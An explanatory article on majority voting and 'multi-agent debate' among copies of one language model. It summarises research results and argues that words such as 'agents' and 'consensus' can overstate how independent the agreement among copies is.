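# "Consensus" and "debate" among copies of one language model

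## How copies of one language model are made to vote and debate

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The same model often gives different answers when run several times on one question, so researchers have looked for ways to combine the answers into something more reliable than a single run. The simplest way is to take a vote. In multi-agent debate, each run receives the others' answers and revises its own before the vote. Researchers call the runs "agents" and call matching final answers "consensus". *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) lists arithmetic, translation and negotiation among the tasks on which earlier work had reported gains from debate. How much to trust an answer because several runs agree on it depends on what the runs have in common.

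### What two copies share and where they differ

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into a prediction. Training sets these numbers. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes two stages: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word over a large body of text, and fine-tuning, which uses additional data to adapt it, for example to be a helpful assistant. Running the trained model ordinarily doesn't change its weights.

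Each run begins with a prompt, the text that a person or program supplies, such as a question, instructions or a role to play. The context is everything the model can refer to as it writes, including the prompt, the output so far and anything a program has inserted. Anthropic compares it to a "working memory". Unless the system adds an outside store or tool, the run's answer depends only on the model's weights, the context and chance.

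Chance enters through sampling. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score z for every token that could come next. The sampling temperature T controls how those scores become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the top-scoring token every time. Each token the model produces joins the context, so one unlikely draw early in a calculation can lead the run to a different number. Users cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* notes that this model ignores any temperature a user sends.

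A copy is a separate run of the same weights, with its own prompt, context and random draws. Copies share everything learned in training, including factual errors and a tendency to misread certain kinds of question, and they usually share the starting prompt too. They can differ in their random draws, in the roles their prompts assign (one copy answers as a doctor, another as a mathematician) and in the text in their contexts. When copies start from identical prompts and have not yet exchanged any text, random draws are practically the only source of disagreement.

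### The majority vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used those random differences to improve chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The usual practice was to generate a single chain by taking the most likely token at each step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and returned the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

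On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. To explain the gain, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that sound chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty chains are less likely to agree. When faulty chains do agree, the vote returns their answer. Voting also helps little when the model rarely produces the right answer. The smaller model UL2-20B scored zero both with and without voting on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words.

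They also tried weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to its chain. This gave 74.1% on the same problems, no better than plain counting, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong chains. The count therefore carried information that the probabilities did not. They called the method a "self-ensemble", a term that reflects the fact that one model cast all the votes.

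### Adding an exchange

Multi-agent debate puts at least one exchange between the first answers and the vote. Later experiments have often followed the version by Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, a paper that first circulated in May 2023. It runs as follows:

1. Each copy receives the question and answers it, with reasons, before any text from the others has entered its context.
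2. A program collects the answers and sends each copy everything the others wrote, with an instruction to treat it as advice and answer again.
3. Each copy writes a new answer. Its context now holds the question, its own earlier answer and the answers of the others.
4. The program repeats the exchange for the planned number of rounds. If the copies still differ at the end, the majority answer wins.

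Wynn and colleagues write the revision step as a formula:

g_i(t) ~ l_i( P( q, o_i(t), g_i(t−1) ) )

Here g_i(t) is panel member i's response in round t, and ~ means that the response is randomly sampled from that member's model, l_i. The model's input is a debate prompt P containing the question q, the other members' previous responses o_i(t), and the member's own previous response. In a panel of copies, every l_i is the same model, so members differ only in the text they receive and in the random sampling of their responses.

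Papers differ in how they count debate rounds. Du and colleagues treat the first answers as round one, so their standard two-round debate contains one exchange. Wynn and colleagues start at round zero and count only the exchanges. Choi, Zhu and Li do the same in *Debate or Vote* (2025), so they can treat the majority vote as a debate of zero rounds.

### One question, three copies, two rounds

An invented example shows what passes between the copies. The question is deliberately easy, to keep the texts short, and a current model would rarely miss it. Copies A, B and C all receive this prompt:

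> A straight road is 60 metres long. Lamps stand along it every 6 metres, with one lamp at each end. How many lamps are there? Explain your reasoning and finish with a single number.

Copy A divides 60 by 6 and answers 10. Copy B also finds ten gaps, adds one because a row with a lamp at both ends has one more lamp than gaps, and correctly answers 11. Copy C reasons that the road has ten stretches with one lamp each and answers 10. A vote at this point would return 10.

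For the second round the program builds a new message for each copy. Copy A receives this one:

> Other agents have solved this problem. One agent's solution: "The road has 10 gaps of 6 metres. With a lamp at both ends there is one more lamp than gaps. 11." One agent's solution: "The road has 10 stretches of 6 metres and each has its lamp. 10." Take these solutions into account and solve the problem again. Finish with a single number.

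Copies B and C receive the same wording around different solutions. The second round could end in more than one way, since it too involves random draws:

| Copy | First answer | Answers inserted for round two | One possible ending | Another possible ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 (from B), 10 (from C) | 11 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 10 (from A), 10 (from C) | 11 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 (from A), 11 (from B) | 11 | 10 |

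The debate can end with the other two copies accepting B's argument about the gaps, or with B dropping its answer and agreeing with them. In both cases, all three copies end up with the same answer.

A program passes text, and only text, between the copies. The code that Du and colleagues released keeps a separate list of messages for each copy. To build the second message to copy A, it takes the latest replies from the lists of B and C, wraps them in stock sentences and adds the result to A's list under the label "user", which is also the label for a question typed by a person. If a person had typed those solutions, or the program had taken them from an old file, A's input would have been identical, and so would the probability of every possible reply. A's own first answer is also in its context as text, under the label for the model's replies.

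When the panel has only one copy, and so no other answers to insert, the same code adds a request to double-check the answer. Researchers use this kind of comparison, called a reflection control, to separate the effect of reading other answers from the effect of having a second try.

### The gains that Du and colleagues reported

Most of the experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and two rounds of debate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tasks: sums with six small numbers, the GSM8K word problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

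| Procedure | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One run that then reconsiders alone | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote of six copies | 75.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate among three copies, two rounds | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

The vote has six copies because three copies answering twice also produce six answers, which keeps the amount of computation comparable. The first version of Du and colleagues' paper (2023) reported a lower arithmetic score for the vote, 69.0%, which made the advantage of debate look about twice as large.

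Some results suggest that the exchange did more than amplify a majority. Du and colleagues show cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the panel still ended on the right one. Seeing each other's reasons also mattered. When the copies received only each other's final answers, accuracy on MMLU was 63.0%, below the plain vote and no better than a single run.

But each of these tasks had only one hundred questions, so debate's four-point lead over the vote on GSM8K amounts to four questions, and each score has a margin of error of almost four points. The lead recurred on two further sets of GSM8K problems, at five and eight points. Later sections compare these early results with newer experiments, including those of Choi and colleagues, who attribute most of the gain to the vote.

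### Same-model panels and mixed panels

A panel is the set of runs whose answers a system combines. A same-model panel consists only of copies of one model, while a mixed panel contains models with different weights. A same-model panel remains one even when its copies are assigned different roles. When Du and colleagues told their copies to answer as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, but the same weights produced all three sets of answers.

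They also tried a mixed panel of ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 word problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two together 17. Twenty problems are too few to show much, and this was a side experiment in a paper mainly about copies. Public accounts can blur the difference between copies of one model and a mix of models. *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, an MIT news item (Gordon, 2023), introduced the work with the phrase "Multiple language models, working in harmony". Copies remain the usual case in research, so Choi and colleagues chose them for their main experiments.

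### A different procedure with the same name

"Debate" has an older meaning in AI research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest before a human judge as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Two debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Here, "judged debate" means this contest, and "multi-agent debate" means the exchange and vote described above.

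In the kind of debate Irving and colleagues propose, changing an answer counts against a debater, while in multi-agent debate it is a normal step. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because the switch concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. In multi-agent debate, the prompts invite each copy to change its answer after reading another copy's. No copy is assigned to attack an answer, and no judge weighs the arguments at the end.

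The procedures differ in the task each copy has and how the process ends, not in whether the participants share weights. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play, in which a system competes against itself, so both sides of a judged debate may also be copies. There are also intermediate designs. Du and colleagues describe one from the same year in which one model answers, a second argues for an opposing answer, and a third moderates until they converge.

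Multi-agent debate ends with a count of the copies' answers rather than a judge's verdict on two opposed cases, and the count is usually lopsided. Du and colleagues report consensus rates between 88.6% and 96.0% at the end of debate on four tasks, but note that the copies sometimes converged on a wrong answer. In the lamp example, the final tally would be three out of three whether the copies had settled on 11 or on 10.

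## What the words "agent", "debate" and "consensus" suggest

At the end of the lamp example, all three copies gave the same number. A developer could report this as "three agents debated and reached consensus", and each word would fit the way researchers describe the procedure. Critics of such language worry that it also leads people to trust the number more than they should. Their case has four steps:

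1. When several agents agree, people ordinarily suppose that each one formed a judgment of its own.
2. Copies of one model do not supply separately formed judgments.
3. Readers, and the people who design these systems, make the ordinary supposition anyway.
4. The words therefore raise confidence in an answer beyond what the agreement warrants.

This argument combines points made by computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists. Several of them were writing about AI vocabulary in general, or about human sources, rather than about panels of copies.

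### What agreement ordinarily suggests

The word "agents" suggests that those who agreed each examined the evidence and drew on their own training, as a patient usually assumes when three doctors give the same diagnosis. "Debate" suggests that somebody challenged the answer and it held up, and "consensus" suggests that everyone accepted it because they found the reasons good enough.

People who agree have often not formed their views independently. Committee members, for example, read the same briefing and reach a consensus by talking. But people normally assume that the members brought some knowledge of their own and could have refused to agree. They drop this assumption when they know it is false, so nobody counts three call-centre workers reading from one script as three opinions. A reader who doesn't know that the agents are copies of one model has no such reason to drop it.

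A more serious objection comes from computing, where "consensus" has a technical meaning that does not imply truth. In distributed computing, several processes, often on different machines, must settle on a single value, such as which of two bank transfers came first. The usual definition requires that no two working processes settle on different values, that some process proposed the chosen value, and that every working process eventually settles. If a clerk types in the wrong amount, the machines can still reach consensus on it. The processes are often identical copies of one program, which suits engineers who mainly want the service to keep running when a machine fails. A computer scientist with this meaning in mind would not take consensus among copies as evidence that an answer is right.

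Papers on multi-agent debate use "consensus" more loosely than the technical definition does. Their procedure ends with a vote because the copies may not settle on one value. Du and colleagues also show panels reaching an answer that no copy gave at the start, whereas the technical definition allows only values that the processes proposed. Their paper is about factuality, so its readers are already thinking about truth when they read the word.

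### Three believers, or one believer asked three times

Copies A, B and C first answered separately in the limited sense that none of them had any text from the others, but they still shared whatever the model had learned wrongly. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which compared groups of agents with solo runs of the same agents, reports that interaction reduces even this separateness.

Researchers in multi-agent systems, who have studied interacting programs since the 1980s, expect more of an agent. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) adopt the field's view that an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and behaves socially, by cooperating or competing with other agents. They grant that language models react and take initiative, but argue that the models lack native social behaviour because developers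 train each one in isolation to answer users, then script its dealings with other models through prompts. Du and colleagues' debate is one of their examples. They write that several such systems "reduce to aggregation mechanisms like majority vote".

La Malfa and colleagues wrote a position paper, supported by counts of the literature. In a field of more than 1,400 articles, they found only 22 that model or discuss agents acting at their own pace. Even that number seems too high, since their list includes Du and colleagues' debate, in which the copies answer in fixed rounds. They cite four papers for their claim that systems amount to a vote, but did not count how many do. Their standard for agency also does not settle whether the agents' judgments are separate. If developers trained a model to cooperate, as La Malfa and colleagues recommend, its copies would still share one set of weights.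 Three different models in a scripted exchange would not meet the standard, even though each had been trained differently.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief offers a way to defend the word "agent" without settling whether models have minds. People can predict a system from its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. They can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals. A chess player does this when expecting a computer to protect its queen, since nobody could work through the program's calculations during a game. Some systems are easiest to predict and explain this way, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the view, and for Dennett that success entitles people to talk of belief.

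The stance works well on a single copy. Anyone who tells copy B that the far end of the road has no lamp can predict that it will change its answer from 11 to 10, and nobody could predict this by inspecting billions of weights. Du and colleagues found that debate worked better when copies received each other's reasons as well as their answers, which also fits a description in terms of arguments and beliefs.

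A panel is a harder case. Before the exchange, A, B and C have the same information and the same task, so the intentional stance gives all three the same beliefs and predicts the same answer from each. When A writes 10 and B writes 11, the explanation lies in the random draws, which belong to the design. The two descriptions also lead to different expectations in other situations:

| Situation | What "three agents agreed" leads one to expect | What "three samples matched" leads one to expect |
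|---|---|---|
| A developer raises the sampling temperature | No particular change | More disagreement |
| A fourth copy receives the same prompt | A fresh opinion, perhaps based on other knowledge | Another draw from the same model, probably with the same answer |
| The model tends to misread this kind of question | One agent may well notice the mistake | All three may repeat it |
| One copy receives a document that the others lack | That agent can inform the others | Nothing definite, without knowing what the document contains |

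The word "samples" fits the temperature and fourth-copy cases better than "agents" does, and probably the misreading too, though how often copies repeat a mistake has to be measured. "Agents" fits the document case better, because the copies then have different information. Dennett's stance can therefore justify saying that the model believes there are ten lamps, but not counting three believers when copies with the same prompt give that answer. To count as separate believers, the copies would need different information or different training.

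### Names in programs and papers

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL before showing that those parts did what the names suggested. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they would mislead the programmers themselves most of all. As a test, he proposed calling a part named UNDERSTAND G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

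Du and colleagues' program partly passes McDermott's test. If the agents were renamed G0034 to G0036 and the debate G0037, the program's lead over the vote in arithmetic would stay the same, so a reader would still have good reason to think that the procedure helps with sums. But nothing in the renamed program would suggest that three parties had each looked into the matter. McDermott proposed his test in a polemic and did not measure whether names mislead anyone. He admitted to treating his colleagues harshly, writing that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper".

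Human-like description has since become common, as Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, show with a measure called AnthroScore. It hides a word such as "model" in a sentence and has a small language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

A = log( P("he" or "she") / P("it") )

A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as human-like if at least one sentence scored above zero. Among nearly 159,000 computer science abstracts, the human-like share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The measure covers how authors write about systems, networks and models. It doesn't track the words "debate" or "consensus", and it can't show what readers conclude. Ibrahim and Cheng consider human comparisons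 useful and want researchers to keep them while adding other ways of thinking.

Technical terms often lose their everyday sense. People don't expect a computer's "memory" to work like a person's, and physics students learn that holding a heavy box still involves no "work". "Agent" has also long been an established term in computer science for a system that selects actions in response to its inputs.

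LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, accept that history but object to words that keep their technical and everyday senses at once. They coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technical term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning while remaining free to deny having meant it. They quote Google's description of AI agents as having reasoning, planning, memory and "a level of autonomy". They argue that when someone presses the point, an "agentic" system turns out to be a loop that generates text, calls tools and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. Up to the 1990s, mostly experts who knew the limits of such words used them, but now journalists, investors and officials read them too.

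*More Agents Is All You Need*, a paper on panels, uses the word "agents" in its title but, as La Malfa and colleagues note, explicitly presents its technique as an ensemble, the usual term for a set of models or runs whose outputs a program combines. The title might mislead someone who reads nothing else, but not an expert who reads the whole paper.

LaCroix and colleagues argue by conceptual analysis with chosen examples. A weakness of their argument is that an honest definition and a convenient retreat can look exactly alike in writing. They judge the use of a term by whether people would foreseeably misunderstand it, without requiring an intention to mislead, so their charge depends on how audiences actually respond.

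*Redundancy Is Not Independence* describes debate and panels of judges as safeguards designed on the assumption that their agents stay independent. But some designers clearly know not to assume this. Wang and colleagues called their vote a "self-ensemble", and Choi and colleagues tested how much of debate's gain comes from voting alone.

### How people treat several reports from one source

Psychologists have tested whether people give less weight to agreement that comes from a single source. In the first experiment in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 American adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, except that all four optimistic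 articles cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

Four experts raised the ratings by 15 points over the group with one article on each side, and four articles citing one expert raised them by 13. The two-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although most participants could later identify which experts the articles had cited.

Perhaps participants had assumed that journalists check their sources, so that being chosen by four journalists counted in an expert's favour. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with student essays on a Swedish tax proposal, in which every favourable essay gave the same six facts. The result was much the same, with rises of 12 and 11 points. In another version, people had to identify the sources before giving a rating. They still did not clearly discount the single source, except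 in an analysis that excluded the highest and lowest fifths of ratings, where they partly discounted it.

The fourth experiment gives some reason to doubt that explaining the problem would solve it. Before reading, participants said whether they would find articles more believable if they had different sources or shared one. Half chose different sources. Even these people did not rate the two kinds of agreement significantly differently, though they were a smaller group and the six-point gap might have been significant in a larger sample.

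People did give repeated reports less weight when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Several articles that relied on one student's sighting counted for 19 points less than articles with separate witnesses, and only four points more than a single article. So people can tell repetition from corroboration when it is obvious that only one person saw the event. They do worse with forecasts and policy, where it is harder to say what an extra source would add.

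A later experiment, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, asked 78 American adults to judge 60 real-world claims after reading posts on an imitation social network. Most gave agreement the same weight whether it was independent or based on shared sources, but some gave more weight to independent agreement.

The mistake could be easier to make with copies of a model than in these cases, because the shared source is much harder to notice. A reader of Yousif and colleagues' articles could see the same expert's name four times. Copies need not cite anything in common, and their answers may differ in wording and reasons.

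### How people treat panels of AI advisers

Two experiments have used AI panels, and their results differ. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots made the same scripted arguments in every condition, so only the number of speakers changed. When the chatbots disagreed with a participant, three of them moved opinions about half a point towards the chatbots' side on a six-point scale, while a single chatbot moved them slightly the other way. Five did not shift opinions significantly more than one.

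The participants felt more pressure to agree with a group, but they didn't report finding its information more reliable. One compared the chatbots to "a high school clique". Song and colleagues suggest that people think of AI agents as running on the same system or data, and so hear their agreement as repetition rather than support. If so, some of the public already discounts agreement among agents, which critics fear it won't do. But Song and colleagues offered this explanation after the fact, and the study didn't test it by varying what people knew about the underlying model. Both topics were also matters of opinion. Song and colleagues describe multi-agent systems as "multiple independent AI agents working together", although a single script supplied the arguments in their own experiment.

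In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants in Japan answered questions that had right answers. They guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answers. People relied on the advice more when the panel was unanimous, but not simply because it was larger. The table gives averages for panels of three, for cases where the participant initially disagreed with the panel's majority.

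| Task | Kept own correct answer, panel unanimous | Kept own correct answer, panel split | Switched to panel's correct answer, panel unanimous | Switched to panel's correct answer, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When people disagreed with a panel, they abandoned correct answers far more often if the panel was unanimous than if it was split, but they also abandoned more wrong ones. Their final accuracy in these cases was slightly higher with unanimous panels, though the difference was statistically significant only for income, so following a unanimous panel was not simply a mistake here. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Tsuchiya and Baba had picked trees that were equally accurate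 but made different predictions, which made their agreement more informative than agreement among advisers with similar predictions would have been.

There appears to be no experiment yet in which people learn that the members of an AI panel are copies of one model.

### Whether the extra confidence lacks warrant

Some extra confidence is justified when copies agree. Wang and colleagues found that votes were right more often than single answers, so agreement carries some information, and the critics' complaint must be about confidence beyond what it supports. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how reliable a unanimous answer is. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 93% of the time when they are unanimous. If the three always gave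 the same answer, the figure would stay at 70%, so treating them as independent would overstate their reliability by about 23 percentage points. Real copies fall somewhere in between, and users can't tell where from the votes, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

However, the words may have little to do with the pressure to conform. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants responded to unanimity, and they might have done the same if the screen had called the advisers "program runs". In a second study, with another 88 participants, the three advisers were made to sound more human. Participants found these advisers more useful on some tasks but, on average, felt no more pressure to conform. That counts against the idea that human-like presentation drives the effect, although a warmer tone is different from the word "agent".

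A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could show two groups the same three matching answers, tell one group that "three agents reached consensus" and the other that "three runs of one model gave the same answer", and ask both how likely the answer is to be right. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the critics make. People often give too much weight to agreement that comes from one source, and words such as "agents" and "consensus" don't indicate that the source is the same.

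### Plainer words

McDermott's meaningless symbols are useful as a private test, but nobody could follow a paper full of them. LaCroix and colleagues ask researchers to prefer precise, literal descriptions, and say that disclaiming a misleading term's everyday meaning in a footnote doesn't excuse using it. Freire and colleagues propose "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. The phrase avoids attributing human motives to the system, but "three agentic tools agreed" would be as misleading about the number of judgments as "three agents agreed".

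Ibrahim and Cheng recommend describing a language model as role-playing, an idea they credit to Murray Shanahan and colleagues. The metaphor is more helpful here because an actor who reads three parts in a play has not given three opinions, and neither has a model that answers as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician.

Reports about panels of copies could follow the same principle without much extra length:

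| Usual wording | Plainer wording | What the change makes clear |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents agreed | Three runs of one model gave the same answer | The runs share their training |
| The agents debated for two rounds | Each run answered, read the other answers and answered again | No run had the task of opposing an answer |
| A panel of experts reached consensus | One model, prompted in three roles, gave matching final answers | The expertise came from prompts |

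Such wording may not be enough. In Yousif and colleagues' fourth experiment, people who had just said that separate sources were more believable still did not clearly apply that belief a few minutes later. A notice that the runs share a model would probably have to appear next to the answer, with an explanation of what that implies.

Plain terms can mislead as well. "Copies" may suggest that the runs always give identical answers. "Samples" suits a simple vote, but after the copies have read each other's answers, it wrongly implies that each answer was drawn independently. Critics of debate borrow psychological words such as "conformity" to describe how copies come to agree. Whichever noun they use, writers who report that three runs matched need to specify whether the runs matched before or after reading each other's answers.

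## What counts as consensus or disagreement in these systems

A report that three runs matched could mean that they ended on the same answer, wrote that they agreed, reasoned in the same way, or gave the same answer again when the question was repeated. People who reach a consensus have usually done all four, so the word "consensus" is enough to describe their agreement, but copies of a model often do only some of them.

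### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose the lamp debate ends as in the table below. After the second round, the program keeps each copy's context intact and asks it to work out the answer again.

| Copy | Reply in round two | Final answer | Answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I agree with B. There are ten gaps, and one more lamp than gaps." | 11 | 11 |
| B | "I disagree with the other solutions. Lamps stand at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 metres." | 11 | 11 |
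| C | "I agree with B. There are ten lamps, plus an extra one in the middle of the road." | 11 | 10 |

A, B and C all answer 11. A and C say they agree, while B objects to what the others wrote earlier but still gives the same answer. Their reasons also differ. A counts gaps and B lists positions, which are both sound methods, but C invents a lamp. The answer is settled for A and B but not for C.

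A program that compares final numbers would classify this as unanimous, while one that searches for the words "I agree" would count two supporters and one opponent.

### How programs declare a consensus

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) defines consensus as no one disagreeing with a proposed solution, even if some stay silent, or, better, everyone explicitly agreeing. The review describes a software-development system that ends each phase of work as soon as two agents agree. Other systems leave the decision to one more run of a model, which acts as a moderator or "chairman". It reads the exchange and writes a single answer, whether or not the members still disagree.

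Designers also influence how much the copies agree. The review cites experiments in which the instructions ranged from "must agree" to disagreeing on every point, and answers were best at a moderately high level of disagreement.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. Each panel had three copies of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, each with an expert role. Under the three "consensus" rules, every copy indicated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion stopped once enough of them agreed. Under the four "voting" rules, the copies discussed for three rounds and then chose among the proposed solutions. The table gives scores for the smaller of two Llama models on MMLU, on StrategyQA (questions that take several steps of reasoning) and on SQuAD 2.0 (a reading test in which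 some questions have no answer in the text).

| Rule | What ends the discussion | MMLU | StrategyQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority consensus | More than 50% state agreement | 53.2 | 59.9 | 43.1 |
| Supermajority consensus | More than 66% state agreement | 54.6 | 56.4 | 44.4 |
| Unanimity consensus | All state agreement | 54.2 | 58.8 | 43.4 |
| Simple vote | Most votes, one per copy | 53.3 | 58.5 | 56.2 |
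| Ranked vote | Best overall ranking | 49.2 | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| Cumulative vote | Most points, with up to 25 per copy to divide | 52.6 | 61.2 | 55.8 |
| Approval vote | Most votes, unlimited per copy | 43.0 | 58.7 | 46.5 |

Stricter consensus made no clear difference to accuracy. Two members of a three-member panel make up 66.7% of it, so read literally, the first two thresholds are the same rule. Their StrategyQA scores still differ by 3.5 points, which suggests how much of the variation in the table is noise.

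Kaesberg and colleagues' main finding is that voting beats consensus by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks, while consensus beats voting by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. Two-thirds of voting's advantage on reasoning tasks comes from a set of murder mysteries on which the small model failed to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. The larger model followed them, and the large gap did not appear. Without the mysteries, voting's advantage with the small model averages less than seven points, nearly all of it from the reading test.

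The copies' readiness to state agreement is more informative. Discussions under the consensus rules ended after 1.42 rounds on average. The average under voting was 3.38 rounds, but voting could not begin until the third round was over. Under approval voting, 59% of discussions never produced a decision, because copies could vote for any number of solutions and often voted for all of them, which produced ties. When copies state agreement this readily, a rule that ends the discussion once they do so will nearly always produce a consensus.

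### Disagreement on instruction

Stated disagreement can arise just as easily. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave three-member panels 50 survey questions about politics and society, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. One panel had three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. A second had Terra and two related models, Luna and Sol, and a third had Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Qian also ran each panel's members in pairs.

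Every member first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then replied to each other for four or five turns. Each turn came with one of three instructions: a friendly one to look for common ground, a hostile one to attack every position, including the member's own, or a neutral one that left the tone open. With each reply, the member also chose a label for how far it agreed with the message it was answering and stated its current option and position, but the program passed on only the reply.

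The table gives results for panels of three. The last column compares each member's first option with its option at its last turn, regardless of the mix of instructions in between.

| Panel | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning disagreement, hostile | Option changed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Terra | 96.3% | 92.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 4% |
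| Terra, Luna, Sol | 83.6% | 76.3% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 4% |
| Terra, Qwen, Inkling | 70.7% | 64.7% | 9.5% | 38.5% | 3% |

With the pairs included, members reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. Yet they chose the same option at the end as at the start in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. Their agreement ratings mostly fitted the text of their replies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated a sample of replies without seeing the members' ratings or instructions, and its ratings matched theirs in 82–92% of cases.

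The instructions had the largest effect on copies. Even so, hostility mostly moved the copies of Terra from strong to qualified agreement, while the panel of models from three developers moved much further towards disagreement. Members chose "strongly disagree" in 9 of 7,797 replies.

Members may have kept their options because nobody really opposed them. On the university question, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement at the start. When told to be hostile, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons but labelled its own reply "strongly agree" because it supported Inkling's conclusion. Inkling gave up one of its reasons and kept its option.

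Qian therefore ran a further test on pairs from the mixed panel, privately instructing one member to argue against the other's conclusion. Every challenger did so, and 76% of the replies leaned towards disagreement. Challenged members changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debate. The arguments did have some effect on Qwen, whose average rating of its own earlier statement, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.76 after a meaningless filler message and 5.54 after a forced challenge. Inkling's ratings hardly changed.

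Real concessions were rare. A copy of Terra switched options every time it strongly agreed with an objection it had received, but the sample contained only 16 such turns. In one exchange from the mixed panel, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling pointed out that people ordinarily read the question as asking whether same-sex relationships are acceptable, and Terra changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Qian suggests that members with the same prompt and knowledge can seldom point out something the others have missed.

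A transcript full of objections is poor evidence that any copy's answer was in doubt, because a developer can produce objections by adding a sentence to the prompt, without much changing the final options. The objections can still be useful, since a good answer should survive criticism and a human reader might learn from them.

Qian's experiment can't show whether the members should have changed their answers, because survey questions about opinions have no correct answers. On the lamp question, a copy does well to keep its answer under pressure only if that answer is 11, which is correct. On the university question, a copy that keeps its answer could be steady or stubborn, and no score could distinguish the two. The results also don't imply that copies always keep their answers, since on questions with correct answers they often switch after reading each other's responses.

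### Asking again

An answer that stays the same throughout a debate may not be settled, because much of its steadiness may come from the model having already stated it. Qian found that the probability Qwen gave to the option it chose averaged 45.9% before it answered and 93.0% once its answer was in the context. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer at all.

Kaesberg and colleagues showed copies a panel's final solution and asked whether to keep or replace it. Copies that also saw the preceding discussion challenged the solution about 10% less often, and 60% less often on StrategyQA. Copies could still reject bad solutions. They challenged 99% of deliberately irrelevant solutions and 75% of wrong ones written by another model.

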